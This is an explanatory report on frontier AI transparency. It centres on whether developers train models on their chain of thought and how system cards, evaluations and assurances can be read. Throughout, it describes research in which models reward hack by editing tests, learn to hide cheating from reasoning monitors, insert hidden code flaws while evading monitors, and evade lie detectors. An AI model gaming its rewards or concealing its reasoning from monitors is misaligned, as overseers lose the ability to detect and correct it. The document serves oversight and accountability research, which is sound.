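# Transparency commitments for frontier AI developers: training on chain of thought, published evaluations and their results

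## What AI developers disclose, and the terms needed to read it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They decide most of what outsiders learn about how they train and test their models. A transparency commitment is a developer's promise to publish some of that information, for each new model or at set intervals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that policymakers and the public know little about how developers build, test and safeguard most advanced models, and least about the models that companies use only internally. The experts accept that a company must sometimes withhold details to protect trade secrets, but note that this leaves independent researchers with less to study.

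The case for disclosure starts with the conflict of interest AI companies have when they test their own models. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained in *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 Transformer article, that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Published detail lets outside experts catch mistakes in a company's tests and gives people such as biosecurity specialists time to prepare for what a new model can do. How much detail they need depends on how developers make these models.

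### How a developer makes a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Each error leads to small adjustments in the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains this model further on chosen examples of the desired behaviour, which can contain written-out reasoning as well as answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), collected thousands of examples with a conversational style of thinking for this stage.

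Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program that compares an answer with the known solution, or a second AI model that rates the response.

DeepSeek's first experiment, R1-Zero, shows the mechanism at its simplest. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A program gave points for a correct final answer (or for code that passed its tests) and for placing the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The algorithm then compared each attempt with its group:

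advantage = (score of the attempt − mean score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 scores

If all 16 attempts have the right format and four reach the right answer, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the text of the four correct attempts more likely and the text of the twelve wrong ones less likely, including all the reasoning before each answer. Over 10,400 such steps, the model's average score on the AIME, a qualifying competition for the US mathematics olympiad, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

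"Training on the chain of thought" means any training in which the content of a model's reasoning affects what the model learns. No grader scored the content of R1-Zero's reasoning. DeepSeek changed this for its later model, R1, partly because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. R1 had at least three kinds of training on the chain of thought. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning, rewarded it according to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, and scored its safety with a grader that received the whole response, including the reasoning. The grader for helpfulness received only the final summary.

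### The chain of thought, and why users rarely see it

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. OpenAI brought the method to public attention in September 2024 with its o1 model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that o1 learned to use its chain of thought productively through reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report* compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until it drowns. The model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. The reasoning model went through the lines first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, found that two of them fitted badly, and answered "coffee bean".

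Safety researchers are interested in the trace because it can contain things that training has discouraged in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that when graders score only the final result during RL, nothing directly rewards the reasoning for looking good. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests. A second AI system can read traces and flag such passages. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect what the model does, and it depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

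Customers rarely see a model's raw reasoning. Anthropic tells programmers in its documentation that they only ever see a summary of the reasoning, and that many of its models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces from the start. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison quotes the company's reasons, which were user experience, competitive advantage and keeping the option of monitoring the traces. Willison, who builds software on such models, read "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop rivals from training on the reasoning, and was unhappy with the decision.

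The fear of copying is well founded. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Anthropic encrypts its models' reasoning for this reason and describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. Korbak and colleagues also raise a safety concern. They argue that if users could read the traces, developers would come under pressure to train them to look harmless, which would make the traces less useful as evidence. They don't recommend for or against showing them. Outsiders therefore cannot test a claim about training on reasoning by reading the reasoning, and must rely on the word of the developer or of someone to whom the developer gave access.

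### Evaluations and benchmarks

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to inform a judgement of risk. A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, used to compare models. A decision depends on the result of a risk evaluation, though its questions may look much like a benchmark's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model under two levels of safeguards) reports evaluations for catastrophic risk near the front and benchmarks of coding and office work about 150 pages later.

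One of the risk evaluations is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches 0.221, the average score of human experts. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. A high score doesn't prove that the model could help somebody make a weapon, so Anthropic also had specialists work through attack scenarios with it and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0.

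Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

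### Where disclosures appear

Most of this information reaches the public in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's training, tests and safeguards. "Model card" usually means the same thing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, uses "model card" in its introduction. Anthropic publishes a card with each release, but other developers have not always done so. Transformer reported that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and that OpenAI issued no card for GPT-4.1.

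Cards also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it on three later dates that month. One revision corrected health scores after OpenAI found a misconfigured test. Citations should therefore include the version's date.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which capabilities would pose a severe risk, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and seven included an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. Frameworks are easy to miss because companies give them different names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

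A risk report covers a company's models together and gathers the evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents and gaps. Anthropic's report of August 2026 describes the company's models and actions as of July 15. Anthropic's system cards then need only explain how a new model changes what the report describes, so a card alone gives only part of the argument. A safety case is a narrower, structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

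Outside evaluators also publish reports. Some review a developer's document, as METR (2026) did with the automated research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Others present the evaluator's own assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, covers the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Who receives a statement, and what kind it is

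Competitors and attackers can read whatever a developer publishes, so developers can show more to an outside reviewer who has agreed to confidentiality. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR got access to each participating company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to unpublished facts about how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which of their unpublished facts could appear publicly, and METR then wrote the public version. METR states at the start of that version that, except where noted, no company redacted anything else important to the conclusions.

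Governments are a third audience. If a developer finds that its model can explain a new route to a biological weapon, officials need to know quickly, but the details should not be published. Governments can also make a voluntary disclosure mandatory, as California has done by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

Disclosures mix statements that need different checks. Anthropic states in its September card that it trained the model partly on synthetic data generated by other models, a claim that someone with access to the training records could confirm or refute. The score of 0.58 in virology is a measured result, which another tester could try to reproduce with the same model and procedure. Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low" earlier, citing uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.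 This rating is a judgement, and a reader can accept every fact and score in the card and still disagree with it.

A document may disclose a lot of one kind of information and little of another. OpenAI reports at some length that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests. But in the section on training, OpenAI explains only that its reasoning models learn through RL to think before they answer. It does not state there whether any grader received the chain of thought, and that information would affect how to interpret the drop in monitorability.

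### A sample disclosure

The following text is invented. A fictional developer, Larkfield, publishes it with a fictional model, Corvid-2.

> We trained Corvid-2 with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. We did not train the model on its chain of thought. Before release we evaluated it for biological, cyber and autonomy risks. It scored 41% on our hardest cyber evaluation, below the 50% threshold in our safety framework. An outside evaluator reviewed our findings, and we judge the risk of severe harm to be low.

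Even Larkfield's apparently firmest claim, its denial about the chain of thought, could be an honest mistake. A developer using DeepSeek's R1 recipe might write the same denial while thinking only of the grader for correct answers and forgetting the language reward, the safety grader and the fine-tuning examples, which also train the chain of thought. Larkfield also doesn't mention checking for accidental exposure, in which a grader sees reasoning that the developer meant to hide from it. Even if the denial is true in every sense, training that scores only final outputs can still change the reasoning, an effect called spillover, and Larkfield gives no measurement of whether Corvid-2's traces remain informative.

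A reader can't tell how many tests Larkfield ran in each of the three areas of risk, or why it reports one score. The 41% could come from 20 tasks or 2,000, from one attempt at each or the best of ten, and from the released model or an earlier version that refused half the questions. Larkfield may have set the 50% threshold before or after it saw the result.

Larkfield does not name the evaluator or say how much access it had. The evaluator may have worked with the model and its raw traces for a month, or only read a draft of this paragraph. Larkfield also does not say whether it had the right to remove the evaluator's criticisms, what scale "low" is measured on, what it withheld, or what it would do if it later found that one of the five sentences was false.

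To make a better disclosure, Larkfield has to complete seven tasks in order. It first has to state which parts of training used the reasoning and how, then check its training records for unintended exposure, and then measure whether the traces can still be monitored. Next, it has to publish its evaluations in enough detail for others to interpret the results, and submit the account to review by outsiders with real access. Finally, it has to limit the public version where details would help attackers or imitators, and bind itself to repeat these steps for the next model.

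## What training on reasoning does to a model

When a developer reports that its monitors found little sign of cheating in a model's reasoning, the model may rarely cheat, or training may have taught it not to mention cheating. Readers can't tell which unless they know whether the content of the reasoning affected training. Larkfield's one sentence about Corvid-2's chain of thought therefore affects how much readers can trust any other finding from the traces.

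Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces are informative. First, a model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models, a later layer's result can get back to an earlier layer only through the written text, so long chains of steps have to pass through the text. Second, models tend to write out their plans even on easier tasks, where they could manage without the text. Training can remove this tendency. The need to write on hard tasks is harder to remove, but it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace, and the incriminating part may be missing.

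### Why honesty and silence get the same score

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, for example by changing the tests instead of fixing the code. Suppose a developer has a monitor, an AI model that reads reasoning traces and flags any intention to reward hack. The developer then uses the monitor in reinforcement learning, so an attempt at a coding task earns a point only if the code passes its tests and the monitor doesn't flag the reasoning.

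The formula for the advantage from DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows what happens next. Take 16 attempts at one hard task, with invented numbers:

| What the model did | Attempts | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 8 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Solved the task honestly | 2 | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Cheated and wrote down the plan | 5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Cheated without writing down the plan | 1 | +1.0 | +2.1 |

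The penalty makes the five open cheats less likely, as the developer wanted. But the silent cheat gets the same boost as the two honest solutions, twice what it got before. Whether silent cheating or honest solving becomes common depends on which is easier for the model to repeat, and on a hard task that may well be cheating. The number of flagged attempts falls either way, so the developer can't use it to find out which happened.

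A calculation by Matt MacDermott, retold in the 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, puts a number on the lost information. Suppose only 10% of a developer's ideas for training would produce an aligned model, meaning one that has the goals its developer intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If it trains models without using the test and throws away those that fail, the share of aligned models among the rest is

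(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and the test is easy to get around, all of them pass and the share stays at about 10%. This result depends on the test being easy to get around, and much of the later debate is about when that is true. A developer that cites a monitor as evidence should therefore disclose whether it also used that monitor in training.

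### OpenAI's 2025 experiment

The first experimental demonstration came from OpenAI. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how much the traces revealed. The researchers were training a model in the same family as o1 and o3-mini, then OpenAI's most advanced, when it found two shortcuts that worked in nearly all of its coding tasks. They prompted GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for cheating. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning.

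They then used a less advanced model to test what happens when the monitor becomes part of the reward. In each task, the model received a small codebase with failing unit tests (short programs that check whether the code works) and earned a reward for making all of them pass. The prompt forbade changes to the tests, but the researchers deliberately left them editable so that cheating would be easy to measure. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they reversed the model's changes to the tests. This measure did not depend on the reasoning or the monitor. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the reasoning.

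The baseline model earned its reward just by passing the tests. Its rate of cheating rose steadily, and halfway through training the monitor caught almost all of it. The other version earned a reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. It produced more honest solutions than the baseline and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor came to catch almost none of it.

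The effect of the penalty also changed during training. To make a fairer comparison, the researchers let each version produce up to 32 solutions to a task and took the first one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised version gave more honest solutions than the baseline and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of accepted cheating started to climb quickly, while the baseline's stayed low. A developer that could see this turning point could stop there and keep the benefit. Baker and colleagues could see it because they had built tasks with an independent check for cheating. Most real training has no such check, so the developer would only see the monitor's alarms becoming rarer.

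OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary for general readers, recommends against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models and advises "extreme caution" even with light pressure. Baker and colleagues accept that a developer may therefore have to release a slightly worse model, or one that costs more to run, to keep its traces useful. They call this a monitorability tax.

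### What later experiments add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), from the University of Cambridge and Qualcomm, repeated the basic result on a much smaller scale in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on programming tasks in which two tests were visible and a third was hidden, and on maths problems in which any negative answer earned full marks. When they added a monitor's verdict to the reward, the model learned to exploit the flaw and get past the monitor.

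*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, reports results for one such model after training on the programming tasks. The model cheated in 86.3% of its attempts, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. The researchers chose this version because it cheated often and concealed it, so the figures show a severe case rather than a typical one.

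The 2025 result may depend on what the monitor can read. Baker and colleagues hid the model's actions from the monitor to study the reasoning in isolation. In a comment discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy objects that this made concealment the easiest way to earn a reward, because the model only had to keep the cheating out of its reasoning and could leave it visible in the code. If the monitor had read both the reasoning and the code, solving the task honestly might have been easier.

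The essay also describes an experiment that fits Levy's objection, in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code while evading monitors. The model could use its reasoning to succeed more often when a monitor checked only the code or only the reasoning, but not when both were monitored, because doing so triggered the reasoning monitor. The cheating in Baker and colleagues' experiment was also very simple, and they expect complex schemes to be harder to carry out without reasoning about them openly.

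None of this shows that a developer's own monitor was strong enough. A developer that has used a monitor in its reward should therefore disclose what the monitor could see, how much of the training it was active for, and which separate measure of misbehaviour the developer checked it against.

### How reasoning changes without a grader reading it

A developer can hide the reasoning from every grader and still end up with uninformative traces. Baker et al. and Korbak et al. both describe how this can happen through spillover. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so if graders reward answers that sound harmless, the reasoning may start to sound harmless too. Human raters can also influence the reasoning indirectly. If they see a trace, or a summary of one, it can affect which answer they prefer. A developer that trains a grader on these preferences then passes on the raters'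 judgement of the reasoning, even though the grader never sees any.

Repairing the training tasks can have a similar effect. OpenAI sensibly used its monitor to find faulty tasks and fix them. But if a developer repairs only the faults that the monitor flags, cheating that doesn't show in the reasoning still earns rewards. Baker and colleagues consider this pressure very slight and had found no evidence of harm from it.

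#### Flawed rewards

The clearest recent evidence concerns flawed rewards. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the grader rewarded the final output correctly or faultily. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty grader rewarded exceeding it. In another, the model scored two responses that people liked equally, and the faulty grader rewarded preferring Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude. In the third, a programming task, the faulty grader rewarded solutions that passed some of the tests but not all.

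Across three open models, versions trained with a faulty reward followed it in 87% of test cases on average, against 5% for the others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases in which they followed the faulty reward. Many of the traces still discussed the task as the prompt described it. For example, a model would reason about staying within the word limit and then write up to three times as much. This differs slightly from spillover, because the behaviour changed without a matching change in the reasoning, but the result for a monitor is the same.

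The difference in tasks probably explains much of why the monitor caught so little here when it caught almost everything in OpenAI's baseline, which also had no penalty on its reasoning. A model that edits tests in a codebase has to find them and decide what to change, which is easier if it reasons in writing, but it can write too many words without any plan. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning.

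Yan and Hewitt's rewards were also unusually perverse, since two of the three were given only for doing the opposite of what the prompt asked. Real graders are typically right in most cases and wrong in some. The experiment therefore shows that output-only training can break the link between reasoning and behaviour, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens in a frontier model. A developer that cites "no grader saw the reasoning" as evidence should also report what it knows about reward hacking in the same training run.

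#### Penalties for drift and length

Many training methods include a KL penalty, a term that lowers the score as the model's probabilities for each next word move away from those of its starting version. Unless the developer restricts it, the penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the answer. If a model can find a shortcut without writing about it, training rewards it for changing its answer but not its reasoning, and the penalty keeps the reasoning close to what it was before the model learned to cheat. Consistent with this explanation, models in early experiments on open models more often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning when the penalty was used. It is not public which frontier developers use such a penalty.

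A KL penalty can also help keep a model honest. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports experiments by FAR, a research organisation, in which the reward included a lie detector that read the model's internal activity. A strong KL penalty towards an honest starting model was one of the conditions under which training produced honest models instead of evasive ones. Developers should disclose whether they used a KL penalty and whether it covered the reasoning, but readers should not treat its use as proof of damage.

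Developers also penalise long reasoning, because generating every word costs money. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and had another model rate, from 0 to 4, how complete and readable its reasoning traces were. On a set of hard science questions the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps, and on AIME problems from 3.87 to 3.63. These drops are modest, and the ratings did not measure whether a monitor could catch cheating. But the penalty acts directly on the trace, and a developer that takes "training on reasoning" to mean only penalising bad thoughts flagged by a monitor could easily forget to disclose it.

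#### Examples from earlier models

In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of earlier ones. If the earlier model had stopped mentioning certain things in its reasoning, its successor can inherit the habit even if no grader ever sees the successor's traces. A search of the new model's reinforcement learning records would not reveal this. A reader of the review adds that traces from a good model could also do harm by teaching the new model that reasoning ought to look nice, but is unsure how much this matters in practice.

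Before reinforcement learning begins, a developer may train a model on examples called warm-start data, as DeepSeek did with R1. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already tends to write, so the starting style can have a lasting influence. Baker and colleagues mention that warm-start data could introduce less monitorable reasoning and that later training could reinforce it, but they don't measure this.

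A useful disclosure would include who or what wrote the reasoning examples, whether any earlier model that supplied them had been trained on its own chain of thought, and how the developer selected them. Selection matters because filtering out traces with alarming content has much the same effect on the new model as penalising them with a grader.

### Can a focus on graders miss the larger causes?

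Shlegeris wrote his review after OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in a small part of its training. He finds it very plausible that spillover and inheritance affect monitorability more than this accidental grading did. He argues that it would be a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on preventing training on the chain of thought, because the traces might still be unreliable even if they succeeded.

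Shlegeris's warning applies to transparency commitments. If outsiders judge a company only by whether its graders read the reasoning, the company has a reason to focus on meeting that test. It could stop penalising bad thoughts in reinforcement learning but remove the same thoughts from its fine-tuning examples. It could then still say that its graders don't read the reasoning, though the traces might be no better.

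But Shlegeris compares these causes with a small accident, and his argument does not show that heavy, deliberate grading is any safer. Grading is also the easiest cause to check, since a company can search its records for what each grader received. There is no such record of spillover, which a developer can detect only by examining the finished model. Outsiders should keep asking about graders, and also about fine-tuning data, penalties and measurements of the traces.

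### Is it ever right to train on reasoning?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes the strictest position. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), he argues against training a model on the method used to monitor it. In his view, developers should train only on the final output, because reading the reasoning is how they find out that something has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a softer norm, that developers should "all else equal" prefer not to train reasoning to look nice.

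Those who disagree point out that all alignment training relies on imperfect signals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who makes this argument about a model's internal activity. Developers already reward answers that merely look good to a judge. He sees no fundamental reason to allow imperfect signals in training on behaviour but forbid them in training on internals, and thinks experiments should decide. He accepts, however, that training on the chain of thought has turned out to be very different from training on final outputs.

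Bronson Schoen replies that training on reasoning differs from training on behaviour because it leaves less to check. A developer that trains only on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning. If it trains on the reasoning too, it has to check the model's internals, and if it also trains on those, it may have nothing reliable left. Schoen also complains that companies have the burden of proof backwards, since they tend to assume a useful method is safe until someone shows that it causes concealment.

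The essay favours training on some signals and saving others for evaluation, provided that the signals are strong and fail in different ways. FAR's work gives some idea of how strong they might need to be. When its lie detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. These thresholds come from one dataset and a detector that read the model's internal activity, so they can't be assumed to hold for a monitor that reads reasoning. But they suggest that training against a weak monitor can be much worse than training against a strong one.

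The effect of training also depends on what the developer rewards. The essay quotes the summary of a 2026 paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, which divides training into a reward for the output and a reward for the reasoning. The two rewards conflict if the model can't earn both without hiding something, and the researchers found that training in this case reduced monitorability. They predict no effect if the rewards are unrelated, and an improvement if the rewards support each other. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language would probably count as unrelated to getting the answer right. A penalty for mentioning a cheat conflicts with the output reward in a task where cheating earns the output reward.

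This distinction is helpful, but developers can apply it only if they know what behavior their output reward actually reinforces. If the developer in the invented example had believed its tests were sound, it would have seen no conflict between passing them and reasoning without any intention to cheat. The conflict came from a fault in the tests, and developers read the traces partly to find such faults.

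Korbak and colleagues want developers to protect monitorability, but they warn against unconditional promises. They think a developer might reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if doing so made the model far better aligned and only slightly less monitorable. A promise never to supervise reasoning could therefore rule out a safer model.

#### Training reasoning to be more informative

The most direct challenge to a blanket ban comes from attempts to use training to improve the traces. Anwar and colleagues reward a model for reasoning that helps to predict its output. For each prompt the model produces several traces, each with its own output. The reward for a trace is

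log (probability of the output given its own trace / average probability of that output across all the traces)

divided by the length of the output. If a piece of code has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average, the logarithm is about 1.4. If its probability is 0.8 after every trace, the logarithm is zero, because the trace told a reader nothing that the prompt had not. No monitor takes part, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. A further penalty discourages changes in which output follows from a given trace, to make it costly for the model to develop a private code.

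The team applied this to the model that cheated in 86.3% of attempts. Averaged over five runs, the rate of cheating fell to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9% of honest attempts. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest attempts.

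These are large gains on a small model, and the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. The team's earlier paper also proves a limit on the method. The information a trace gives about an output is the sum of what it gives about the property a monitor is looking for and about everything else, so a trace could let a reader predict the variable names in a program without revealing whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

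Yan and Hewitt tried another fix. They showed a language model a range of attempts with their rewards, asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour, and added the description to the prompt during training. Their graders still scored only the output. The trained models then mentioned the faulty reward much more often in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

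A yes-or-no question about training on the chain of thought puts these methods at a disadvantage. Anwar and colleagues' reward acts directly on the reasoning, so a developer that used it would have to answer "yes" and look worse than a competitor whose flawed rewards had made its traces useless. A developer that deliberately trains on reasoning should instead state what it rewarded, whether a monitor took part, and how well a monitor not used in training detected known misbehaviour before and after that training.

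## Stating whether a model was trained on its reasoning

A better statement than Larkfield's one-sentence denial about Corvid-2 would address separately each practice that can train a model on its reasoning, and would cover every stage of training after pretraining. Someone judging a statement can check it against those practices and stages and note any the developer left out.

### Six questions to answer

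1. Did any grader receive the reasoning? The developer should answer for each grader. With DeepSeek's R1, for example, the safety grader received it and the helpfulness grader did not. If human raters saw traces or summaries of them, the statement should include that too.

2. Did anything score the reasoning for its content, style, language or length? A length penalty needs only a word count, so a developer can truthfully report that no grader read the reasoning and still have trained the model to write less of it. The statement should give the rule by which reasoning gained or lost points.

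3. Did the developer fine-tune the model on written-out reasoning, and who or what wrote it? The writer could be a person, an earlier model from the same company or a competitor's model. If it was a model, readers also need to know whether its own developer had trained it on its reasoning.

4. Did the developer filter those traces? Removing traces that end in a wrong answer is very different from removing traces that mention cheating. The statement should give the criteria and the number of traces removed under each.

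5. Did the developer change the training after someone read the traces? It might have repaired a faulty task, rewritten a prompt or replaced some of the starting examples. This is now a practical question for any large developer. OpenAI, for instance, monitors all training runs in which Astra uses tools, including the reasoning. Reading a trace doesn't train the model, but acting on what it contains can.

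6. How much of the training did each practice affect? The developer has to state what the percentage is a share of. Suppose a grader receives the reasoning in 2% of episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task), and these are long tasks with 20,000 words of reasoning each, while all other episodes have 2,000. The grader then receives about 17% of all the reasoning the model writes during reinforcement learning.

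A developer may train a model on its reasoning in some stages of training but not others. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes four stages for Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second stage, reinforcement learning on hard questions with checkable answers, plausibly took most of the computing after pretraining, though Alibaba gave few details about it. The fourth covered 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and matching people's preferences. If a developer denied training on reasoning only in the second stage, the denial could cover most of the training after pretraining but omit the fourth stage, where the developer is most likely to judge how the model behaves.

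### The assurance about GPT-5

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to help determine whether the model's scores and reasoning traces could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the scores and traces were not misleading. OpenAI asserted that there had been "no direct training pressure" on GPT-5 "to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning", and that it saw no particular reason to expect the traces to be less monitorable than METR would assume.

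The published wording is a summary, so readers can't examine what OpenAI itself wrote. Lucas Sato, answering a reader on METR's behalf, said that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

METR used nearly the same assurance in its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and printed each assurance next to the assumption it was meant to support. METR needed to assume that training had given the model no incentive to hide relevant information, but OpenAI's assurance covers only direct pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. Spillover and flawed rewards can create such an incentive without direct pressure, so the assumption could be false even if the assurance is true. The new report's line about monitorability still refers to GPT-5, so it is unclear whether OpenAI gave a fresh answer for the new model. METR states that it did not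 independently verify the assurances and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked AI companies in 2025 to disclose whether and how they train against the chain of thought. He thought OpenAI was doing better than its competitors, but that its assurances were too general for outsiders to judge for themselves. He did not assume that all such training is harmful. He also pointed out that starting examples and prompts can change the chain of thought, although people would not normally call them pressure on the reasoning.

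One reply to Greenblatt was much harsher and called the wording exploitable enough to be actively misleading. Finding out whether a new safety technique encourages concealment takes a lot of extra work, and until somebody does it, the company that invented the technique can honestly claim to know of no direct pressure to obfuscate. The reply's example was deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The writer feared that outsiders would take a carefully worded denial to mean that nothing had put pressure on the reasoning, when the company meant only that it had not repeated the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

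This criticism shows that a company could give the same assurance after very different kinds of training, though not that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to hide anything. A small calculation illustrates the difference between those kinds of training.

### Two training set-ups behind one sentence

Suppose Larkfield gives the GPT-5 assurance about Corvid-2. During training, the model responds 16 times to a request it should refuse. It refuses 12 times and complies 4 times. In 4 of the refusals, the model considers complying in its reasoning before deciding against it.

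In one possible set-up, the safety grader receives only the final answer and gives a point for every refusal. In the other, it also receives the reasoning, and gives the point only if the model refuses without ever having considered complying. Larkfield might choose the second design because it wants the model to learn good habits of thought. DeepSeek's formula gives these advantages:

| What the model did | Attempts | Grader receives the answer only | Grader receives the answer and the reasoning |
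|---|---|---|---|
| Refused without considering complying | 8 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Considered complying, then refused | 4 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Complied | 4 | −1.7 | −1.0 |

When the grader receives the reasoning, training penalizes a refusal with candid reasoning exactly as much as doing the harmful thing. The model can recover the lost points by leaving its doubts out of the trace. Larkfield never intended to reward hiding, so it could sincerely deny any direct pressure to obfuscate in both cases. But if asked whether any grader had received the reasoning, it could not sincerely answer "no" in both cases.

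### OpenAI's newer wording

In the monitorability section of its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that it is "fairly confident" that there are "no significant direct CoT [chain of thought] grading pressures". This improves on the GPT-5 assurance in one respect, because OpenAI can check its training records for grading. The GPT-5 wording, "to hide or obfuscate", refers instead to an aim or an effect.

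The hedges are harder to interpret. "Fairly confident" may reflect real uncertainty, since OpenAI had already found that graders received the reasoning in some earlier training, as Redwood Research recounts. "Significant" needs a number because it could exclude a tenth of a percent of episodes or several percent, and OpenAI doesn't give a threshold in that passage.

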